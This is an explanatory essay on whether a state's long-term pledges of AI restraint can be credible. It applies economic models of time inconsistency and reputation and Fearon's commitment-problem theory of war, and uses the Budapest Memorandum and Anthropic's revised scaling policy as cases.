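# Can a state's long-term AI pledges outlast the government that makes them?

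## What does a long-term AI pledge promise, and what can break it?

A long-term AI pledge is a state's public promise about how it will, or will not, use advanced artificial intelligence over decades. The usual reason for wanting one is fear that a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Countries that see this coming may try to stop it while they still can, and a promise of restraint is meant to reassure them. But the promise has to hold years later, when the state that made it may be much stronger and have different leaders. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to inflation, and scholars of international relations have studied it as a cause of war. Research on AI pledges is new, and governments have made only modest promises so far.

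### What governments have promised so far

The United States and China made their most recent promises in the autumn of 2026. Their presidents had agreed in Beijing in May that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet that named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and added a communication channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) China's State Council published its own version a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the SI dialogue would meet again "by" November, while the State Council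 wrote that the AI dialogue would meet again "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's bulletin on the deal, *Urgent* (2026), also used "AI".

The two governments promised only to talk. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the analysts it cited valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

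The November understanding has more substance but less of a written record. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent applied the rule to "any military decisions" in the first half of a sentence and only to "major military actions" in the second. Anyone who wanted to hold a later government to the rule would first have to settle which scope applies.

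*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. There is only a fact sheet, a statement from China's State Council and a cabinet member's television interview. A US treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and a statute must pass Congress. A fact sheet needs neither, so the current president or a later one can drop what is in it without repealing anything. The same looks true of the Chinese statement.

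China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, sets out a broader principle. It calls on states to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when supplying them with AI products and services, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. This comes closer to a promise not to dominate, but it is a declaration of principle addressed to every state, with no means of checking or enforcing it. China also issued it while trailing the United States in AI, and a state that is behind gives up little by asking leaders to behave well.

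A long-term AI pledge has to survive a government's view that being ahead is a reason not to cooperate. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September 2026, when asked about working with China on AI, Trump said he would rather not because the United States was ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about sharing the technology and slowing its development, not about ruling anyone, so the remark does not imply a threat. A week later, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he rejected such cooperation again while announcing a voluntary accord among the leaders of six US technology companies.

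### The promise not to dominate

The pledge that would matter most is a promise by a state that has AI dominance, or expects to have it, not to use its position to impose its values or its rule on others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as countries, even if it easily could. They call this policy restraint, and note that the United States has already promised to respect other states' sovereignty in general terms, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A promise not to impose values asks for more than restraint in their sense. A country can survive and still find that foreign AI systems shape what its schools teach and its broadcasters report, a kind of breach that is harder to see than an invasion.

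Armed rivals and smaller states would both rely on such a pledge. An armed rival that does so gives up the chance to attack or sabotage the leader's AI programme before it is too late. Some strategists expect rivals to use that chance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states would deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from cyber operations against training runs up to physical attacks on data centres. Patell and Guest expect a frightened rival to cut corners to keep up, so one that trusts the pledge can also develop its own AI more carefully. Smaller states, which have no such option of attack, give up independence. They buy the leader's AI instead of building or pooling their own, and after some years they can hardly do without it.

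In both cases the other side has to give something up before the leader does, so the pledge is worth little unless it is a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept. Game theorists use a stricter test and call a commitment credible only if keeping it would be the rational choice when it falls due. Patell and Guest mention that test but allow that real governments may believe a promise that fails it.

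"AI dominance" here means a lead in AI so large that no other state can resist or punish the leader. The usual term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage", but its definition varies. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a version in which the leader gets its preferred outcomes across every lever of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. Their version includes permanence, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

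### Could any state get that far ahead?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a lead in AI would not let a state escape retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that the leading state would need either a first strike that destroys every weapon the rival could fire back or a near-perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody can rehearse, against an opponent who can multiply decoys. Defence is harder still. Missiles can change course at random, and even if a shield stopped them all, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

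Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear arsenal makes it very dangerous to invade. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. A weaker side can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome, and a people defending its own form of government will usually care more than a foreign power that wants to change it.

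Fearon's nuclear reasoning is a good argument about whether the United States could subdue China, but it applies much less to whether either could pressure a state without nuclear weapons, such as Peru. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Fearon grants that AI could make armies better at taking territory from the others. He also doesn't claim to rule out every route to control. He calls it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of people to adopt its owner's view, and expects more distrust and division instead. That is a judgement about how persuasion works, and his nuclear reasoning doesn't support it.

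In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND expects very powerful AI to arrive in many small steps and unevenly, strong in some fields while still weak in others. He argues that even a real lead would take years to turn into usable power, because discoveries need validating and goods need manufacturing. On this view, there is no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest, and rivals have time to respond. He proposes that the United States and China make formal commitments not to attack each other's AI progress and show restraint in using new capabilities, though he concedes that the two trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

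But gradual progress does not guarantee that a lead fades. Sytsma, also at RAND, built an economic model of a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. The outcome depends mostly on one parameter, which measures how today's technology gap affects tomorrow's. The gap shrinks if the parameter is negative, because know-how spreads, and grows if it is positive, because better AI helps to build better AI. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different settings. The gap shrank in about a fifth of the runs. Between 39 and 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, ended with the leader at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, which amounts to growing about 26 percentage points faster every year.

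Those shares reflect Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the key parameter evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so the gap was self-reinforcing by assumption in roughly five runs out of eight, and 96 per cent of the 100-fold outcomes came from such runs. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. It does show that a lead can compound without any sudden leap, which Mazarr's argument about gradualness does not address. It also bears on the follower's decision to wait. When the gap was self-reinforcing and the follower's side acted only once the leader was five times richer, the toughest countermeasures in the model averted a 100-fold gap in only 12 per cent of cases.

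Wealth alone does not let a state rule others, and Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so. Fearon would add that a 100-fold advantage in income does not make North Korea safe to invade. Given these arguments, complete dominance over nuclear-armed rivals seems unlikely, while dominance over many other states seems much more plausible. How long it would last depends largely on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

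### Why fear is enough

A pledge can be useful even if Fearon is right, because governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a leader who wrongly expects a disarming strike may attack to prevent it. Patell and Guest base their case for restraint on the same point.

A pledge could prevent a war even if a rival doesn't fully trust it. Let *L* be the loss that the rival would suffer under foreign domination, *C* the loss it would suffer in a war to prevent it, and *p* the chance of domination if the rival does nothing. In a simple model, the rival attacks when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. To estimate *p*, the rival multiplies the probabilities it gives to three beliefs, which Patell and Guest list: that AI dominance is possible, that the leading state is on course to get it, and that the leading state would use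 it to crush others. Suppose the rival puts these at 30, 50 and 40 per cent (the numbers are invented). Then *p* is 6 per cent, and the rival attacks if *C* is 5 per cent of *L*. A pledge that halves the last probability lowers *p* to 3 per cent, so the rival does not attack.

If the rival is certain of the first two beliefs, the same pledge lowers *p* from 40 per cent to 20, and the rival still attacks. A half-believed promise therefore helps most while dominance is still uncertain. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion without the numbers, and add that a rival which expects to catch up needs the promise to hold only until then. The fear seems limited for now. Mazarr reads most reports on Chinese thinking as describing a long contest over the use of AI, with no approaching moment of defeat.

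### Three ways to break one promise

Suppose a leading AI state persuades a smaller neighbour to run its hospitals, schools and public broadcasters on the leading state's AI systems. In return, the leading state's president sincerely promises never to use those systems to push that state's political values. Ten years later, the systems are quietly favouring one side in the neighbour's elections. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

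In one, the president is still in office, wants the same things as before, and is no stronger. But the neighbour has already relied on the promise and installed the systems, which it cannot easily replace. The president now gains nothing more by keeping the promise, and would gain a great deal from a small nudge before a vote on a military base. Economists call it time inconsistency when the best plan today stops being the best choice later, even though the planner's goals have not changed.

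In another case, the president would gladly cheat from the start but holds off because the neighbour could retaliate by cutting off minerals that the leader's chip factories need. Then the leader's AI finds a substitute for the minerals, and the threat no longer deters the president. This is a power shift, a change in relative strength that removes a state's reasons for keeping a bargain.

The promise can also break while the minerals still matter and keeping it still benefits the country, if the president loses an election to someone who thinks the purpose of the country's power is to spread its values and who will accept the consequences of a breach to do so. Patell and Guest call a change in what a state's decision-makers want a type shift. The obvious cause is succession, the replacement of one leader or government by another. But a type shift can also happen under the same president,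 if ten years of holding such power lead them to want what the promise ruled out.

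## Why would a government break a promise it meant to keep?

The president who nudged a neighbour's election once that country depended on the leading state's AI had made the promise sincerely and still wanted the same things. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic explanation of this kind of time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott imagined a government whose policymakers know what their actions will do and when, in a society where everyone agrees on what a good outcome would be and never changes their mind. They asked whether such a government should follow a rule fixed in advance or have discretion, meaning the freedom to choose afresh at each moment. They found that discretion typically leads to worse outcomes, even though a government that has it can always do what the rule would have required.

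A government may break a promise it meant to keep because other people plan around what they expect it to do. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and the government would have no houses to protect and no dams to pay for. But would-be builders can foresee that once enough houses stand on the plain, a government that cares about its citizens will protect them, because by then the dams will be worth their cost. So people build the houses, and the government builds the dams it had hoped to avoid. Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building there as a way out.

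How well society fares, *S*, depends on what the government does later, *g*, and on what people do beforehand, *x*. Changing *g* affects *S* directly, and also indirectly by (∂*x*/∂*g*) × (∂*S*/∂*x*), because people who foresee a different *g* choose a different *x*. A government making the best plan would count both effects, but one with discretion counts only the direct effect, since it can no longer change *x* by the time it chooses *g*. The two approaches agree only if the indirect effect is zero, either because people's choices don't depend on what they expect or because those choices don't matter to society. Neither is true of an AI pledge. Rivals decide today whether to sabotage a data centre partly on what they expect the leading state to do in ten years, and their decision matters a great deal to that state.

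Kydland and Prescott stress that a government can break its promise even when policymakers weigh the whole future at every step, because nothing makes a later government care about how expectations of its policy shaped people's decisions years before.

Good intentions do not help either. The economist Robert Barro, who developed the theory further, remarked in *Rules versus Discretion* that the case for binding policymakers applies even to well-meaning ones, and perhaps especially to them (Barro 1984, writing about inflation). The flood-plain government breaks its word out of kindness, and a state with AI dominance might do the same. Suppose it has promised never to interfere in other countries' politics, and its AI systems could quietly bring down a government that is starving its own people. A kind president would find the promise very hard to keep, though a callous one might not bother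 to intervene. Other governments would know this when they decided whether to rely on the promise.

### What a surprise is worth

Barro and David Gordon turned the argument into a small model of inflation in 1983. In the model, inflation is bad in itself, but unexpected inflation brings a temporary boom. Barro explains that taxes and welfare payments can hold the economy below the level a government would like, so the government wants the boom. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of the government's debts, which works like a tax that nobody had time to avoid.

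Let π be inflation in per cent, and πᵉ the inflation that people expect when they agree wages and prices. The cost to the government is

(*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

where *a* measures how much inflation hurts, and *b* how much the government gains from each percentage point of surprise. Take *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2. A negative cost is a gain.

People form their expectations first, and then the government picks π. One more point of inflation adds *a*π to the cost and brings a benefit of *b*, so the government stops where the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a* = 4. The expected rate does not appear in that answer. The government prefers 4 per cent inflation whatever people expect, as its costs show:

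| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 | 8 |
| Government delivers 4% | −4 | 4 |

If the government promises zero inflation, people believe it and it keeps its word, its loss is 0. If it surprises them with 4 per cent instead, the inflation causes a loss of 0.25 × 16 = 4, but the surprise brings a benefit of 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a net gain of 4. People who can do this sum will expect 4 per cent from the start. The government then delivers 4 per cent, which surprises no one and so produces no boom, and its loss is 4.

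Keeping its promise does not help the government if nobody believed it. If the government delivers zero inflation when people expected 4 per cent, it causes a slump, because they have already agreed wages and prices to match their expectations. The resulting loss is 8, the largest in the table. Barro objects to calling the zero-inflation outcome "time inconsistent" because, without something to enforce it, it is not an equilibrium.

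For an AI pledge, π stands for how far the leading state exploits its dominance, and πᵉ for how far other states expect it to. Low expected inflation corresponds to acquiescence, where rivals leave the leader's data centres alone and smaller states buy its AI for their hospitals. Surprise inflation corresponds to the leader exploiting its dominance after they have acquiesced. The leader gains *b* from each step of exploitation that others failed to prepare for, and *a* reflects the burden of domination on the leader through resistance, policing and lost trade.

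When other states foresee exploitation, they arm themselves, sabotage the leader's programme and refuse to buy its systems, while the leader uses whatever advantage it has. The leader would be better off if it could make a believable promise and keep it. Quiet good behaviour is not enough, as the entry of 8 shows. If a leading state holds back but its rivals assume that it won't, it gives up the gains from exploitation and still faces the sabotage.

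### Where the comparison with inflation fails

A central bank sets inflation repeatedly. If it causes unexpected inflation this year, wage negotiators will be suspicious of it next year, and that prospect may persuade it to keep its promise. But a state might seize dominance only once, and if it succeeds, other states may have no later chance to punish it.

Kydland and Prescott's government also wants what its citizens want, so inflation that hurts them counts as a cost to the government. A leading state need not care about foreigners in this way, and its *a* may be small to begin with. AI could make *a* smaller still by making surveillance and policing cheaper. If *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while *b* stays at 2, the level of exploitation the government prefers and its gain from a successful surprise (*b*²/2*a*) both rise from 4 to 20. A promise that was only mildly tempting to break when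 the government made it can therefore become very tempting to break without any change in what the government wants.

Workers who distrust a central bank can only ask for higher wages. A nuclear-armed rival that distrusts a leading state can start a war.

### Growing too strong to be believed

In the inflation model, the government is as powerful after its promise as before. A state that is pulling ahead in AI becomes more powerful, and a shift in power can by itself cause a war. Fearon, who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, made this argument about shifts in power in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. States sometimes miss that bargain because each hides its real strength or resolve. But Fearon showed that they can fight even with full information,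 if one of them is about to grow stronger and cannot commit to not using that strength.

Suppose two states compete for a region worth 100 a year to each of them for ten years (the numbers are invented). If they go to war, each side loses 50 and the winner gets the region for the remaining years. In the first year, each side has an even chance of winning. From the second year on, AI gives one of them a 90 per cent chance.

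If the declining state fights at once, it can expect half of 1,000 minus its costs of 50, which is 450. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most all of the first year's 100. After that, the declining state would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning the remaining 900, so it could expect 90 minus 50, or 40, from a war, and the rising state would not have to offer it more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140, so the declining state attacks.

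The rising state has good reason to prevent this. It could hand over the first year's 100 and promise the other side 400 of the remaining 900. Each state would then get 500 instead of the 450 it expects from war. But in the second year, the rising state can offer 40 and keep 860, and the other side will accept because it would get no more by fighting. Both states can foresee this in the first year, so the other side cannot rely on the promise, even though it would benefit both states and the rising state may fully mean it.

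Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that the same mechanism lies behind several apparently different causes of war. A large, rapid shift in power can defeat any bargain, because the rising state can compensate the declining one for future losses only out of what it has now. If the declining state's chances in the example fell by five points a year instead of forty at once, they would still reach 10 per cent by the ninth year. But each year's loss would be small enough for the rising state to cover out of that year's 100, and neither side would need to fight. If Mazarr's forecast is right and AI turns into usable power slowly and unevenly, rivals will therefore have less reason to strike first, whatever the leading state promises.

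In the previous section's example, a half-believed pledge prevented a war only because the rival was unsure what the leading state wanted. Patell and Guest argue that better information can reassure a rival that merely misreads the leading state's motives, but when that state will have a real incentive to break its word, something has to change the incentive. They add that a penalty that looks severe now may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and that an aggressive government could behave well for as long as it needed to and then stop.

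### Ukraine gave up its warheads first

Fearon also considered bargains over sources of strength, such as strategically important territory. A state that gives up a source of strength, such as nuclear weapons, is weaker in the next negotiation, so it may refuse an offer that looks fair.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil, with about 1,900 strategic warheads. On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and by June 1996 it had sent its last warheads to Russia. After that, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if the others broke their promises, which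 had no end date. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

The settlement's exchange of warheads for fuel went much better. Under a January 1994 agreement, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia was to deliver fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations over the same period. Either side could have stopped if the other did, and the exchange went ahead. The promise about borders had no similar protection. American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" so that nobody could read the memorandum as a duty to send troops. The signatories promised to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments, but when Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia did not take part.

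Moscow kept operational control of the missiles, and Ukraine would have needed time and a great deal of money to turn them into its own deterrent, so the warheads may have protected it less than people now suppose. Vladimir Putin also broke a memorandum that his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, had signed. But Putin himself had signed a treaty on the border with Ukraine in 2003, so the change of leader cannot be the whole explanation. In March 2014 he gave a different explanation, arguing that if Ukraine had just had a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing.

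A smaller country that closes its own AI programme and runs its public services on the leader's systems would be in much the same position as Ukraine in June 1996, when it had given up its last nuclear warheads. It would do better to ask for an exchange in stages, as Ukraine did when it traded warheads for reactor fuel, though that works only while the country still has something to withhold.

### A promise dropped under the same chief executive

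In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. The company promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, with Dario Amodei still its chief executive, it replaced the policy and dropped that promise.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

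In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds for dangerous capabilities were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. The US government had done little about AI safety, and policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company might also be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic quoted a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

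The old promise always allowed exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how they grew broader. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version requires less by default, and Anthropic will adopt the stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

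Barro had warned about exceptions of this kind. He wrote that a rule allowing more inflation in wartime may be better than a rigid one, but that outsiders struggle to tell a real emergency from cheating, and policymakers tend to blame emergencies. He wanted exceptions only for well-defined events such as major wars. It is much harder to establish whether a competitor's safeguards are "equivalent" than whether a war has broken out, and the company that wants to go ahead makes that judgment itself.

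Critics objected most that other people had acted on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, though he preferred an open admission to a silent breach later. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said that the company and its staff had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called that poor judgement. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the recruits were like people who build on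 a flood plain because they trust the government to protect them, and then find that it won't.

Many of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, were rather negative at first but came to accept the change because they thought admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

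Whether this was time inconsistency in the strict sense depends on why Anthropic changed course. If a pause was always going to look like a mistake once competitors were close, the company could have predicted in 2023 that it would not want to keep its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that as far as he can recall, they back out of demanding safety promises every time they have to keep them, with one partial exception. But if Anthropic learned something new about its tests or about politics, it was revising a plan in response, which is not the problem Kydland and Prescott described. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also not been at the company when it made the promise, so there had been some change, below the top level, in who shaped the policy. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it seems likely that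 both explanations are partly true.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's decision came from competition among the companies rather than from the character of its leaders.

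Anthropic has since held back even though no promise required it to. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

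The delay was real restraint and should count in the company's favour. But the company delayed at its own discretion, so nobody outside could have planned around it. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) had said explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Barro defined discretion as promising only to do whatever will best serve one's objectives when the time comes. A rival state deciding whether to attack a data centre needs to know in advance what the leader will do.

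Anthropic's public promise lapsed in under two and a half years with the same person in charge, so keeping a government in office would not be enough to keep its pledge. In some ways a state is harder to hold to its word than a company. Governments can regulate a company and its staff can resign, but no court can force a great power to comply. However, a state can put its promise into a treaty or a statute, whereas Anthropic could change its policy with only its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

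Anthropic said it could not risk stopping while competitors pressed on. A state still racing for AI dominance could say the same, and probably would, but a state that already had dominance would have no competitor close enough to fear. It would instead be tempted to exploit its position, and Anthropic's decision is no evidence of how anyone handles that temptation. Anthropic's policy does promise that if the company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise applies only while Anthropic itself judges that it has a significant lead.

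## Would a dominant state keep its word to protect its reputation?

When a government borrows from abroad, its lenders usually have no collateral to seize. Barro thought most indebted countries still keep paying because a country that defaulted would lead future lenders to expect it to default again. A leading state might keep an AI pledge for a similar reason. If it broke its word to one country, others could stop relying on it, and it would lose the benefits of their trust for years. The inflation model in the previous section left out this motive because its government chose only once.

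### How repetition can enforce a promise

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, let the government choose the inflation rate again every year. It announces a rate, and people believe the announcement if last year's inflation matched what they expected. Otherwise, they expect the rate that a government with discretion would choose for one year, then trust the government again.

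With the previous section's numbers (*a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2), a government that has promised zero inflation gains 4 by delivering 4 per cent instead. The next year people expect 4 per cent, the government delivers it, and it loses 4 instead of nothing. Because that loss is a year away, the government multiplies it by a discount factor *q*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year's gains and losses count today. If *q* is 0.9, a loss of 4 next year counts as only 3.6 today, which is less than the gain from cheating. People can work this out, so they don't believe the promise of zero inflation.

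They will believe a less ambitious promise. If the government promises a little inflation, it gains less from a surprise, and at first this gain shrinks faster than the penalty does. Barro and Gordon call the gain from a surprise the temptation and the discounted penalty the enforcement. For a promised rate π, they are

temptation = (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π)²

enforcement = *q*(*a*/2)[(*b*/*a*)² − π²]

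The lowest rate that people will believe is the one at which the two are equal:

π = (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

With *b*/*a* = 4 and *q* = 0.9, that is about 0.21 per cent. With *q* = 0.5 it rises to 1.33 per cent. For a government that cares nothing for the future it is 4 per cent, the same as for a government with no reputation to lose.

For an AI pledge, π again stands for how far the leading state exploits its position. A patient leader could credibly promise to exploit it very little, but not to abstain altogether. The limit on full abstention depends on the exact form of the cost function, as Barro and Gordon acknowledge, and on the public's forgiving the government after one year. Longer distrust deters cheating more, and in their model it has no drawback because a government that fears it never cheats, so permanent distrust works best.

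Permanent distrust looks like a less attractive punishment when outsiders can't tell cheating from bad luck, because they will sometimes punish a government that kept its word. They could easily make that mistake with AI, since a foreign AI system that slants a broadcaster's political coverage may be following an order from the dominant state's government or may have a flaw in its training data.

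Barro and Gordon also could not satisfactorily predict how long people would withhold their trust, because any of several patterns of forgiveness can last once everyone expects it. A leading state considering a breach therefore cannot know whether it would face one bad year or decades of hostility, and its rivals cannot use the theory to choose which to threaten.

### When others never forgive

Suppose that other states respond to a breach by never trusting the leader again, which costs it *P* a year from the following year on. With a discount factor of *δ*, the total penalty in today's terms is

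*δP* + *δ*²*P* + *δ*³*P* + … = *P* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

The leader keeps its word if its one-time gain from breaking it is no larger than the discounted total of the yearly penalties that would follow. If the gain is 100 and *δ* is 0.95, then *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is 19. A penalty of 10 a year adds up to 190, so the leader keeps the pledge, but it would break the pledge if the penalty were 4 a year, which adds up to only 76. The break-even penalty is a little under 5.3 a year.

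Dominance lowers *P*. As the previous section explained, other states may get no later chance to punish a dominant one. Patell and Guest add that such a state might care less about how the others treat it. In the earlier example, the leader's chip factories needed a neighbour's minerals. A boycott by that neighbour might cost the leader 10 a year at first, but only 4 a year once AI has found a substitute. The leader would then break its pledge, even though it is as patient as before and the prize is no bigger.

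The neighbour may have to worry even before that happens. Barro and Gordon note that reputation fails to restrain a government if everyone knows when the relationship will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so the government will cheat then. People who foresee this will distrust it in the last year however it behaves the year before, so it has no reason to behave well in that earlier year either. The same reasoning applies to every year before that. The arrival of AI dominance could be such an ending.

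An uncertain ending does less harm because it works like a lower discount factor, but the effect can still be large. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that other states permanently lose the ability to punish the leader. This effectively lowers *δ* from 0.95 to 0.855 and reduces the value of the penalty of 10 a year from 190 to 59, so the leader would break its word while the others could still punish it.

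The calculation also assumes that others notice the breach. If there is an even chance that they never do, the expected penalty falls from 190 to 95, which is less than the 100 gained by breaking the pledge, so the leader breaks it. Reputation should therefore protect a country better from invasion than from AI systems that quietly favour one of its political parties.

The other assumption is that the leader gains only once. A state that controls its neighbour's politics may gain every year. A gain of 10 a year, starting at once, is worth 200 when *δ* is 0.95, so a penalty of 10 a year that starts a year later does not quite deter the state. Greater patience does not close that gap, because it raises the value of the gains as well as the penalties.

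The other states must also be willing to punish the leader for breaking its word. In the inflation model, distrust does people no harm, since they protect themselves by expecting high inflation. But a boycott hurts both sides, and a small country that runs its hospitals on the leader's AI may not be able to give it up.

### What a costly signal can show

If the leader will soon be too strong to punish, it might try to show beforehand that it doesn't want to exploit its position. Patell and Guest tested this idea with a game between a leader and a rival, adapted from earlier models by Fearon and Powell. The leader is either restrained, and gains nothing by exploiting its dominance, or aggressive, and gains *V_D*. Only the leader knows its type, but both sides know the odds of each.

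The leader moves first and chooses a signal that reduces its own payoff by *m*. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. War ends the game, and each side loses *c*. If the rival does not attack, the leader becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its position. If the leader does so, the rival loses *V_B*, which is more than *c*. If the leader holds back, both sides enjoy the ordinary benefits of peace, a payoff of zero in the game.

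The signal can take several forms, which differ in when the leader pays. Tying hands means arranging to suffer a cost later if, and only if, one breaks the promise. A sunk cost is one that the leader pays at the start whatever happens, as when a government spends money on mobilising troops. It pays an instalment cost later, again whatever it does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. An aggressive leader's payoffs are as follows:

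| | Tying hands | Sunk cost | Instalment cost | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival starts a war | −*c* | −*c* − *m* | −*c* | −*c* |
| Leader exploits its dominance | *V_D* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | −*V_B* |
| Leader holds back | 0 | −*m* | −*m* | 0 |

For a restrained leader, zero replaces *V_D*. In an example with invented numbers, *c* is 20, *V_B* is 100 and *V_D* is 60.

A public pledge is the usual example of tying hands, with *m* as the reputation the leader would lose by breaking it. If *m* is at least 60, even an aggressive leader does no better by exploiting its dominance than by holding back, so the rival can safely leave the leader alone. Both types of leader make the pledge, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's character from it, and only the penalty keeps the rival safe.

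If *m* is only 30, an aggressive leader makes the same pledge, waits until it is dominant, and comes out 30 ahead by breaking it. The pledge therefore doesn't change the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader is aggressive. Under the first section's rule, the rival goes to war if that estimate is above *c*/*V_B*, or 20 per cent. So a pledge with too small a penalty does not reassure a rival that is sure the leader will become dominant.

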